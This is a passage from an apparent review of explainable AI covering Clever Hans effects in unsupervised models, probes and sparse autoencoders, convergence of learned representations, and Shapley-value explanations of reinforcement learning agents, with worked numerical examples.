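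The fish result is weaker because part of each drop may come from a changed mix of fish. The researchers gave the classes different weights in the pictures with people, so that the presence of a person would no longer hint at the species. SimCLR did no worse with people than without them, while Barlow Twins did 5.5 points worse. The errors are better evidence. On pictures with people, more than 70% of the errors made with SimCLR and Barlow Twins put the fish into one of the six classes where people are most common, compared with 55% for the network trained on labels.

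### Explaining an anomaly score

Factories often have many photographs of good products and few of defective ones. An anomaly detector therefore learns from good products alone, scores each new image by how unusual it is, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. This score is the number to explain. In a basic detector, it is roughly the squared distance from the new image to the nearest training images, calculated with the same soft minimum as in kernel k-means. The attribution works backward through this calculation, first dividing the score among the training images, with most of it going to the closest, and then dividing each share among the pixels in proportion to the squared differences between the new image and that training image.

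Squared differences add up over the whole image, so faint noise can add more to the score than a visible defect. Suppose a scratch changes 100 pixels by 0.5 each, on a scale from −1 to 1. It adds 100 × 0.25 = 25 to the score. If noise makes all 50,176 pixels differ by 0.03 from the nearest training image, it adds 50,176 × 0.0009, or about 45. A good product then scores 45 and a scratched one 70. A threshold of 57.5 separates them, although nearly two thirds of the scratched product's score comes from noise.

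Suppose better software is then installed that smooths each new image. If half of the 45 came from noise in the new image and half from noise in the training image, a good product now scores about 23 and a scratched one 48. The detector no longer raises an alarm for the scratch because removing noise from the new image lowered the score.

Kauffmann and colleagues used photographs of bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood, and shrank them with a crude method that keeps single pixels, including their noise. To see which patterns mattered, they expressed each image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and attributed the score to the waves. True defects appeared mostly in the waves of medium fineness. The finest waves, which contained wood grain, specks on pills and single bristles, also contributed to the score.

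They then shrank the test images with a common method that smooths them. The detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. Its F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most defects and raises few false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The score fell from 0.93 to 0.74 for a variant that adds up absolute differences, and so gives faint noise more weight, and from 0.92 to 0.85 for PatchCore, a more advanced detector that compares features from a trained network.

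An earlier attempt to measure such flaws covers more kinds of detector. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, add detectors that compress and rebuild an image, with the squared error as the score, and networks trained to map good products close to one point, with the squared distance from it as the score. All these scores are distances, so the same kind of attribution works for each. They define

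Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy,

where explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the attribution and a map of the defect drawn by hand. On toothbrushes, the network had a detection accuracy of 96.4% and a Clever Hans score of 76.0, so its explanations agreed with the maps only to about 20%.

The Clever Hans score is useful for finding suspicious cases, but I would not read it as a measure of how wrong a model's reasons are. If a detector is always right and relies evenly on a quarter of the defect's pixels and on nothing else, the cosine similarity is 0.5 and the score is 50, even though every pixel the detector uses belongs to the defect. The score also requires maps of the defects, which a factory without labels does not have.

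### Causes and repairs

Clever Hans effects in supervised learning usually come from the data, such as a watermark that happens to occur with one class. Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) argue that in unsupervised learning they come less from the data and more from inductive biases, the preferences built into a model and its training. CLIP is trained to match images to captions, which amplifies printed text. SimCLR and Barlow Twins suppressed the same logos, presumably because they are at the edge of the picture. Anomaly detectors have no labels from which to learn to filter out fine noise.

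The argument is strong for the anomaly detectors, because the flaw follows from how the score is calculated, and collecting more photographs with the same noise would not remove it. It is fairly strong for trucks, since the models responded differently to the same pictures. It is weakest for the X-rays, where the data alone could have produced the error.

The repairs are simple. For anomaly detection, the researchers blurred all images before training and use. After blurring, the basic detector's F1 score was 0.94 with crude resizing and 0.93 with smooth resizing, and PatchCore's scores were 0.97 and 0.96. For CLIP, they removed the internal feature maps that responded most to the logo. Removing five nearly eliminated the gap, with accuracy at 85.2% on the original trucks and 85.0% on trucks with logos. Removing twenty lowered both figures to 81.2%.

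They recommend repairing the unsupervised model itself, since otherwise everyone who builds on it has to find and fix the same flaw. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) concludes from earlier work that neither larger models nor self-supervised training solves the problem.

### Testing an attribution without labels

The usual test removes the features that an attribution ranks highest and measures how much the embedding or the similarity changes. It needs no labels, but an image with a grey hole in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the embedding may change because the image is strange and not because the hidden part mattered. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore requires a faithful attribution to predict what happens when features are changed, and requires the model to have been trained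 on such changes. Most image encoders do not meet the second requirement. Baniecki and colleagues reduce the problem, but do not remove it, by letting the user give more weight to versions of the input in which most patches and words remain visible.

Different tests can also favour different methods, so a claim that one attribution method is the most faithful means little unless it names the test. In Baniecki and colleagues' comparison, a rival method that scores only links between image and text did best at matching several words to several objects, scoring 0.92 for four objects, but did poorly when they removed patches and words in order of importance. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) also found that the ranking of explanation methods for classifiers depended heavily on the model, the dataset and the test.

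The logo experiment suggests a better standard, which is to test what an attribution predicts. If it attributes an error to a logo, adding the logo to other images should mislead the model too. This is easy to check with realistic images, and the prediction could have proved false. However, the check only works for causes that occupy a place in the image. The study on counterexamples notes that attribution can miss a model's sensitivity to geometric changes such as rotation, which have no particular pixels to highlight.

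### Whether a reason can be wrong before there is a task

Definitions of the Clever Hans effect usually mention a task. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* starts from a model trained to approximate a target y. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) defines a shortcut as a feature that lets a model do well without a valid strategy for "the underlying task". An embedding has no y, and its makers may not know what others will use it for. This raises the question of in what sense PubMedCLIP matched two X-rays for the wrong reason.

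An embedding that relies on the annotations in X-rays is arguably not making a mistake, because which features matter depends on the task. An archivist sorting old X-rays by hospital should look at the annotations and ignore the lungs. CLIP's response to text is harmful for recognizing trucks but useful for finding photographs of shop signs, and removing the feature maps that respond to text would make the model worse for that search. BiLRP uses no labels, but the researchers picked X-ray pairs from the same diagnostic class, which already suggests that the disease should make them similar.

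*Rectified LpJEPA* (2026), which introduces a method for learning representations with many zeros, interprets similar evidence the opposite way. Given a photograph of a cat in front of a laptop, one version of the model gave much of the attribution to the background and retrieved pictures of laptops. In a cat classifier, this would look like a textbook Clever Hans effect, but the paper treats it as a sign that the embedding keeps information without favouring any later task.

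Still, a reason can be wrong before anyone names an exact task. It seems to be wrong relative to a range of uses, and that range can be known much earlier. An anomaly detector in a factory has no labels, but its task is to find defects, and wood grain is not a defect. PubMedCLIP was built for medical images, where most foreseeable uses concern the patient.

Users can also say in advance which changes to an image should not affect the model's output. A factory can require its defect detector to give the same verdict whichever software shrinks the image. A hospital can require that the X-rays ranked most similar to a given one stay the same when someone covers the annotations. Users can check both requirements on unlabelled images, because neither depends on knowing whether an image shows a defect or a disease.

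## What a learned representation encodes

After a hospital traces the similarity of two X-rays to their annotations, it still doesn't know what else the model encodes about its patients. The embeddings may also contain information about the disease, which a classifier may or may not use. To find out, the hospital has to determine what information the representation holds, in what form, and whether anything uses it. Individual coordinates often don't stand for anything, so interpreting them one by one may not work.

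### Why a coordinate may mean nothing

Suppose a network looks at pictures of discs and computes the embedding (s, b), where s is the disc's size and b its brightness, both relative to the average. A large disc of average brightness gets (2, 0), and a bright disc of average size gets (0, 2). Rotating the space by 45 degrees gives new coordinates:

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (b − s)/√2.

The two discs are now at (1.41, −1.41) and (1.41, 1.41). Their inner product is still 0 and each vector has length 2. A linear classifier can make the same predictions as before if its weights are rotated too. But neither coordinate measures size or brightness any more, and the network could learn either pair of coordinates unless something in training favours (s, b) over (u, v).

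Researchers call a representation disentangled if each coordinate follows one of the independent factors that vary in the data. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee this for arbitrary unlabelled data. In the disc example, if s and b are independent and follow the same normal distribution, then so do u and v. One process could sample s and b and paint the disc, and another could sample u and v, convert them to a size and a brightness, and paint the disc from those. Both processes produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so no number of pictures is enough to determine which process made them. But a representation that is disentangled for one process is entangled for the other, because changing u alone changes both s and b. The argument extends to other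 distributions because each factor can be transformed to follow a normal distribution before the rotation and transformed back afterwards.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that the theorem ignores. It lists three ways to get around the theorem: explicit supervision, implicit supervision and inductive biases. Labels for brightness would be explicit supervision, and pairs of pictures that differ only in brightness would be implicit supervision. One inductive bias is to assume that the factors are independent but not normally distributed, and that the data mixes them linearly. If s and b are uniform, the discs fill a square, which the rotation turns into a diamond. In a diamond, an extreme value of u forces v close to zero, so u and v are not independent. A method that searches for independent coordinates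 can therefore recover the original axes, apart from their order, sign and scale.

Training may leave more than a rotation undetermined. In a linear autoencoder, the encoder could stretch one coordinate tenfold and the decoder could shrink it back, which would change the distances between embeddings but not the output. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) proves that in this model, whether distances agree from one run to the next depends on the training procedure. The paper's experiments confirmed this for linear autoencoders, but several of its predictions failed in ordinary trained networks, which don't meet the theorem's assumptions.

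### Probes and their controls

A probe is a small supervised model that predicts a known property from embeddings. A linear probe can work equally well after any rotation of the embeddings, so using one doesn't require knowing which coordinate holds the information. But because the probe learns from labels, high accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the representation encodes.

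Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this with a second, meaningless task. Their real task was to predict a word's part of speech, out of 45, from the embeddings of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. Grammar is no help there, and the probe has to memorise the labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

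| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe did almost as well on nonsense, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that it makes individual words easier to recognise.

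*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that control tasks assume the representation holds no information about the random labels. But the labels depend on the word, and a word's representation usually reveals which word it is. The paper's own probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which would have made it the least selective probe, although other tests suggested the opposite.

A control is more informative if it tests for a shortcut the probe could plausibly use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will help when copied into a run where it answers directly. Early states help more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. On a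 scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat their controls by an average of about 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. All 50 probes at the main layers beat their controls.

Probes can also show in what form a model holds information. DINOv2 is a vision model trained on images without labels. It cuts an image into patches and computes an embedding for each. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, asked whether the embeddings x and y of two patches reveal that both belong to the same object. Their linear probe scores each patch and adds the scores, which can't work in general. If patches of one dog score 1 and patches of another score −1, the sum is 2 or −2 for the same dog and 0 for different dogs, and no single threshold separates 0 from both. The product does, since it is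 1 for the same dog and −1 for different dogs. Their best probe is therefore built on products:

probability of same object = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b),

where W₁ and W₂ reduce each embedding to a few dimensions and σ converts the score to a probability.

This probe was right for 90.2% of patch pairs in the large version of DINOv2. Always answering "different" would be right for 72.6%, so the probe made about two thirds fewer errors. It reached 84.2% on a similar network trained with labels and 82.9% on CLIP, but only 76.3% on MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches. The ability therefore seems to depend more on the training objective than on the architecture.

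*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) finds that the probability that the probe joins two patches of one object falls steadily with the distance between them, down to a floor above zero, whatever the object's size. The probe also joins two separate objects more readily if they are of the same class. Neither effect is visible in the single accuracy figure. The model has information about which nearby patches belong together, but it does not fully divide the scene into objects.

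### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a property that somebody thought to test. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a list of candidate features without labels. It is a small network trained on another network's embeddings, or on the activations of one of its inner layers. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

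Here h is the embedding, z lists how strongly each feature is active, and ĥ is the rebuilt embedding. The function σ now sets most entries of z to zero. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + αL(z),

where L(z) penalises activity, for example by adding up the strengths. Some versions have no such penalty and keep only the k strongest features. There are usually many more features than coordinates. Each feature has a fixed direction in the embedding space, a column of W_dec, and a person or a language model names it by looking at the inputs that activate it.

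Sparsity can determine the axes when similarities do not. Suppose every disc is unusual in size or in brightness, but never in both. The embedding (3, 0) then needs one feature of strength 3 along the size axis. Along the rotated axes it needs two features of strength 2.12, for a total of 4.24, so training for sparsity favors the original axes. If the discs are spread evenly in every direction, sparsity no longer favors either set of axes.

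Fel, Wang and colleagues (*Into the Rabbit Hull*, 2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on DINOv2. The autoencoder described each image patch with about 8 of its 32,000 features, and its reconstructions captured more than 88% of the variance in DINOv2's embeddings. To measure how much a task relies on a feature, they multiplied the feature's average strength by the weight that a linear model trained for the task gives to the feature's direction. The 50 most important features for outlining objects all followed contours. The features important for estimating depth responded to perspective lines, shadows or changes in texture.

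DINOv2's top three features for recognising rabbits, foxes and cats included one that was active everywhere except on the animal. When Fel and colleagues masked the animal, the feature vanished. The feature therefore depends on the animal, although a heatmap of where it is active would suggest that DINOv2 recognises rabbits by the grass. Other results fit less well with the idea that concepts are sparse, independent directions. Three features were active across the whole dataset and recorded a patch's position, and some features came in opposite pairs, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. The researchers suggest that a concept may be a region around typical examples rather than a direction.

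### Whether two autoencoders find the same features

If the features a sparse autoencoder finds belong to the network, a second autoencoder should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They matched the features one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a pair as shared if both methods matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The autoencoders shared 30% of their 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B and 42% of about 32,000 for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, so each run had missed features that looked just as real as those it found. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the network's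 activation space rather than a list of what the model uses.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found more agreement, though they compared only decoder directions. On average, a feature reappeared in another run with a probability of about 0.75. About half reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth in 5% or fewer. The unstable features together spanned nearly the same part of the space each time, which suggests that different runs learned different axes within it. In a synthetic test, 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. As with the evenly spread discs, the data determined the plane but not the axes within it. The researchers acknowledge that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real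 network.

They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. The share of stable features fell sharply, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, so a high-scoring description is poor evidence that a feature is real.

Two sparse autoencoders can reconstruct their input about equally well and still learn mostly different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, or pieces of text. When an autoencoder was trained on 5 million tokens, its reconstruction was close to the reference's, but only 2% of the features matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. They prove that the features converge as the data grows, but the proof assumes that all the best solutions contain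 the same features in some order, which is in doubt. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends that researchers report stability across runs alongside reconstruction error.

### Whether networks hold human concepts

Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that anyone can understand a network by naming its parts. A unit associated with one concept is often associated with others too, and other units are often associated with the same concept. One unit in an image network, for example, responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. Changing the units associated with a concept also generally doesn't affect the output as changing the concept should. Freiesleben and König describe a bird classifier whose predictions barely change when a unit that responds to wings is removed. They find this unsurprising because dropout, a common training technique, penalises reliance on single units,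 and because people share concepts partly out of a need to communicate, which image classifiers don't have to do.

One reply is to look for directions instead of single units. Suppose an embedding is h = (3, 2) and the direction for wings is w = (0.6, 0.8). The wing signal is h · w = 3.4. Setting the first unit to zero leaves a signal of 1.6, so a later layer may still detect a wing. Removing the whole direction, by computing h − (h · w)w, gives (0.96, −0.72) and a signal of 0. Adding a positive multiple of w strengthens the signal. A concept may therefore still have a causal role even if cutting one unit has little effect.

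Recent interventions show that some learned features affect what a network computes. Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off stable features harmed GPT-2's next-token predictions much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. This was true even though the unstable group was about 1.6 times as active in total, with each unstable feature active on 0.18% of tokens on average and each stable one on 0.44%. Li and colleagues report that removing the same-object signal from DINOv2 makes it worse at downstream tasks, though the follow-up study still lists a causal account as future work.

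Even single units can have the causal role of a concept. In the truck experiment with CLIP, removing just five internal feature maps nearly eliminated the harm from added logos. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the analysis of single elements a "hopeless enterprise".

Their doubts about human concepts are better supported. The DINOv2 feature that is active everywhere except on the rabbit matters for classification, but few people would have thought of it. Interventions also don't identify one correct list of features, because very different lists can pass the same causal test. In one test, Ghosh and colleagues switched off the features for one class and checked that the other classes were unaffected. Autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens did about as well as the reference, although hardly any of their features matched it.

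### Whether different models converge

Separately trained models represent inputs in different coordinates, so researchers compare them by relations that a rotation doesn't change, such as which inputs are neighbours. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues conjecture that networks are converging to a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained with different objectives, on different data, or one on images and another on text. They took 1,024 pictures with captions, found each picture's 10 nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's 10 nearest in a language model, and measured how much the two sets overlapped. The overlap was larger for better language models.

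In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) object that large models can look similar by chance. Wider embeddings raise some similarity scores even for unrelated data, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to pick the highest score. To correct for this, they shuffle the pairing of pictures and captions many times and find the score τ that shuffled data exceeds only about 5% of the time. They then rescale any score s above τ to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), so with τ = 0.4 a score of 0.5 becomes 0.17. After the correction, the correlation between language ability and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' complete tables of similarities, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between language ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the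 distances between them.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even this agreement is coarse. The overlap between the nearest neighbours in vision and language models was 0.135 among 1,024 pairs but 0.008 among 15 million. In a small collection, a picture of a car may have only one other car nearby, which is then its nearest neighbour in both models. In a large one, its nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose in the vision model and a car of the same make in the language model. Two vision models or two language models still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. Agreement between images and text held steady only when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection's size.

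Shi and colleagues reply that these studies use tests that differ in strictness. An input's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it among millions of inputs than among a thousand, so the drop comes at least partly from testing finer distinctions. They also attribute the loss of the CKA trend to the correction for taking a maximum over many layers. When they compared fixed layers, the trend kept its direction, so they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proposes that models share relations rather than exact distances, and its evidence includes the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models shared joined nearest neighbours, so this measure adds little to neighbour overlap.

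The reply explains why the numbers differ, but it doesn't establish a common representation. As Koepke and colleagues point out, identical representations would match at every scale. Some of the similarity also doesn't come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones, so training made them less alike. Models can also learn different things from images. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes features for perspective and depth that were active in DINOv2 but not in the other vision models it compared.

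*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers disagree about what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity alone can't settle what a representation is about, and that researchers need to examine how the system uses it. Two medical models that both group X-rays by their annotations would agree closely, whether or not either had learned to recognise the disease.

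## An agent's actions, their outcomes and the predicted return

An agent uses its representation to choose actions, which have measurable consequences. Beechey and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that navigates by road signs showing the direction and distance to its destination. At the first junction, the car turns right. One can ask why it turned right, how much the length of its trip depends on having read the sign, and why an observer expects the trip to take as long as it does. The explanation targets of these three questions are, respectively, the agent's action, its outcome and the predicted return.

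Behaviour is the probability that the agent takes a given action in a given state. An outcome is a consequence of that behaviour, here the return that the policy actually obtains from that state. A prediction is an estimate of that return, and may be based on information that the agent ignores. Beechey and colleagues point to several earlier papers that attributed a value network's output to the state's features. This explains the prediction but not why the agent acts as it does. Beechey and colleagues also say that none of the earlier Shapley methods explained outcomes.

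### The Shapley value

They divide all three quantities with the same formula. Suppose a state has n features, which form the set F, and let v(C) be the quantity of interest when only the features in the subset C are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over every subset C of F that leaves out i, and |C| is the number of features in C. The second bracket is the change that occurs when feature i becomes known in addition to C. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of revealing the features in which exactly those in C come before i. With two features, feature 1 receives half of v({1}) − v(∅) plus half of v({1, 2}) − v({2}).

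Suppose parties A, B and C hold 49, 49 and 2 seats in a parliament, and a vote needs a majority. The function v is 1 for a group of parties that can win the vote and 0 for any other. The second party to join a group always completes the majority, and each party joins second in two of the six possible orders. All three therefore have a Shapley value of 1/3, even though C has far fewer seats than A or B.

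Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule meets four conditions. The shares add up to v(F) − v(∅), features with the same effect get equal shares, a feature with no effect gets nothing, and the shares for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the shares for each game. The proof takes v as given, but for an agent someone has to construct it.

### Hiding part of the state

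A policy needs a complete state as its input, so it doesn't define what the agent would do with a feature hidden. Training a new agent without the feature would answer a question about a different agent. Beechey and colleagues use the steady-state distribution instead, which gives the share of time that the agent spends in each state while following its policy. If only the features in C are known, the agent could be in any state that matches the current one on those features. They average the policy's action probabilities over the matching states, weighted by how often the agent visits them:

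π_C(s, a) = E[π(S, a) | S matches s on C].

Like the expected grade in Laura's study, this is a conditional mean, so it has the smallest squared error of any guess based on C alone. Predictions work the same way, with the estimated return in place of the action probability.

Outcomes need a different treatment because hiding a feature from the agent doesn't change the environment. It can change the return only by making the agent act differently. The agent therefore follows π_C whenever it is in the state being explained and its normal policy everywhere else, so any change in the return comes from the features hidden in that state.

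| Target | The quantity with all features known | The quantity with only C known |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Probability of action a in state s | Average probability of a over the matching states |
| Outcome | Return that the policy obtains from s | Return if the agent acts on C alone in s and normally elsewhere |
| Prediction | Estimated return from s | Average estimate over the matching states |

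Partial information can lower the return. In one of the paper's examples, an agent starts in one of two neighbouring squares in the bottom row of a grid and has to reach the top of the right-hand column. From the right-hand square it should go up. If it knows neither its row nor its column, it goes up with a probability of 6/7, because up is the correct move almost everywhere, and its return from that square is 6.83. If it knows only that it is in the bottom row, the probability falls to 2/3, because in the left-hand square it should go right, and the return falls to 6.5. If it knows the column, the return is 7, whether or not it also knows the row. The row's Shapley value is therefore the average of 6.5 − 6.83 and 7 − 7, or −0.17.

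### Two agents and two road signs

The car's first sign reads "right, 10 miles" and its second reads "left, 2 miles". Each turn gives a reward of −1 and arriving gives 10. Rewards are not discounted, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would lead to a different route of the same length. Turning right at the second would take the car off the map and end the trip, with a return of −1 from that junction.

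Beechey and colleagues compare two agents. Agent A follows the direction if it can see it and otherwise turns at random. Agent B needs only one of the two features, and turns at random if it can see neither. These are the Shapley values:

| What is divided | A: direction | A: distance | B: direction | B: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of turning right at the first junction | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
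| Return from the first junction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Return from the second junction | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Predicted return at the first junction | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Predicted return at the second junction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the direction raises Agent A's probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1. It doesn't change the return, because both routes are equally long. A passenger who asks whether the sign mattered therefore needs separate answers about its effects on the turn and the trip.

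At the second junction, a wrong turn reduces the return from 9 to −1. Without the direction, Agent A makes that turn half the time and averages 4, so the direction contributes 5. Agent B gets 9 with either feature. Whichever feature it learns first receives the 5 and the other receives nothing, so each receives 2.5 when averaged over both orders.

The predictions are the same for both agents because both drive the same route. The car passes each junction once, so an observer who can't see the sign expects the average of 8 and 9, or 8.5. An observer who sees a distance of 10 miles knows that the car is at the first junction and lowers the estimate to 8. The direction "right" gives the same information, so the two features share the drop of 0.5. The distance therefore helps to predict Agent A's return even though Agent A never uses it.

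To tell A and B apart, we need to know how each behaves when part of the sign is hidden. Averaging over the steady-state distribution can't show this difference. Both agents turn right at "right, 10 miles" and left at "left, 2 miles", and they see no other signs, so the averages are identical and both agents get B's values. The distance then receives 0.25 for Agent A's turn, even though the distance did not influence it. The same happened with the two perfectly correlated features in the earlier supervised example.

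Sampling the hidden feature independently of the visible one would fix this for Agent A. It would sometimes produce the sign "left, 10 miles", where A would follow the arrow, and the direction would again receive the full 0.5. Beechey and colleagues prefer not to do this in general, because the resulting combinations may be impossible states in which the policy's response means little. They also expect most trained networks to use every feature to some degree. Their defence is reasonable if the question is which features carry information about the action. But testing whether the car uses the distance requires changing the distance while keeping the arrow fixed, which produces a sign the car would never encounter on its route.

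### When decisions and forecasts come apart

A feature can also matter to the outcome and be useless for predicting it. When two perfect players play noughts and crosses, every game ends in a draw, so the expected return is zero from every position. Suppose the opponent has two in a row and the agent has to block. The opponent's two marks get the largest outcome attributions, because an agent that couldn't see them might not block, and could lose as a result. All the prediction attributions are zero, since no mark makes a draw more or less likely.

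A feature's contributions to the agent's action, its return and its predicted return can even differ in sign. Beechey and colleagues trained an agent on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, where the hidden code has two letters, each A or B, and every wrong guess carries a penalty of 1. After guessing AA, the agent learns that exactly one letter is correct. This clue contributes positively to the agent's choice of the next guess and to its return, because it narrows down the codes. It contributes negatively to the predicted return, because two codes are still possible and a clue of zero would have left only one.

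Such explanations are easy to believe once someone has interpreted them. In an earlier paper, the same researchers accidentally swapped the contributions of the x and y coordinates in a taxi game and published an interpretation of the swapped values. They now warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms, and that users should test any hypotheses drawn from these values.

A user also can't understand the whole policy by averaging these explanations over everything the agent does. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's contributions to the probability of an action always average to zero over the steady-state distribution. In the road-sign example, that method gives the distance a contribution of 0.25 to the probability of turning right at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. Contributions to predictions also average to zero, but contributions to outcomes generally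 don't.

### The cost of an explanation

An exact explanation requires v(C) for every subset C of the features, and each value is an average over states. The number of terms therefore grows like 2ⁿ times the number of states, where n is the number of features. Minesweeper on a four-by-four board has 16 features and about 175,000 states, so a single explanation takes about 11 billion terms.

In November 2025, two of the researchers, Beechey and Şimşek, replaced both steps with neural networks in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*. They train the first network to predict the policy's action probabilities from states with some features masked. Because different states can look the same once masked, the network minimises squared loss by predicting the average of their action probabilities, which is the required v(C). A second network learns to output the Shapley values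 of all features at once. To explain outcomes, they train another network to estimate the return for any combination of a state and a set of visible features.

In a Mastermind game with 8 features and 53 states, each network's mean squared error against the exact values fell below 0.01. A typical error was therefore below 0.1, which is small compared with a contribution of 5 to a return, but not compared with a contribution of 0.25 to a probability. Errors in the first network also made the later ones less accurate. In a grid environment, the number of training updates grew with the number of states but hardly with the number of features.

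The largest game had 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training the two behaviour networks took about 1.2 million and 0.7 million updates, about as many as in a game with 24 features. Nobody can compute the exact values for games of this size, so the networks' accuracy is unknown. A low training error for the second network shows only that it agrees with the first.

A variant drops the first network and draws one matching state at random for each update. The noise from these draws averages out during training. In the small game, the variant halved the total training time for behaviour explanations and gave results as accurate as training on exact values. The researchers have not yet studied whether people find the explanations useful.

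### Actions, sequences and policies

In a survey published in October 2026, Saulières counts 176 works on whole policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences of interactions. Saulières suspects that work on classifiers has influenced this distribution, since most methods for classifiers explain either one decision or the whole model.

This division by how much of the agent's activity a method explains crosses the one between behaviour, outcomes and predictions. The road-sign example has a question for every combination:

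| | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | Why did the car turn left at the second junction? | How much return did reading the second sign secure? | Why is the predicted return 9 at the second junction? |
| Sequence | Why did it turn right and then left? | Why did this trip earn 8? | Why did the prediction rise from 8 to 9 on the way? |
| Policy | When does the car follow signs? | Which features does its average return depend on? | Which features do the predictions generally rely on? |

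Beechey and colleagues explain one state at a time, so their work falls almost entirely in the top row. A method's row alone is not enough to interpret it. Saulières lists reward decomposition among the methods for explaining single actions, but it splits an expected return by source of reward. Policy summaries, which show the agent in selected situations, belong in the bottom row and mostly concern behaviour. Many disputed explanations of agents seem to come from computing an answer for one cell and reading it as an answer for another.

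### Saliency maps for game-playing agents

Most action-level methods that rank features use saliency maps, according to Saulières. A saliency map is a heatmap over the input image that shows which regions affect a network's output. It is the simplest method to transfer from supervised learning, because it treats a policy network like an image classifier, with actions in place of classes.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a widely used version for agents that play Atari video games. They blur a small patch of the screen and measure how much the action scores change:

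saliency = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²,

where I is the original screen, I′ is the blurred one and π(I) is the list of action scores. If blurring a patch changes the scores from (2, 1) to (1, 1), its saliency is 0.5. Greydanus and colleagues used the maps to study what strong agents attend to, whether they decide for the right reasons and how they change during training. In a test with non-experts, the maps improved people's ability to reason about the agents.

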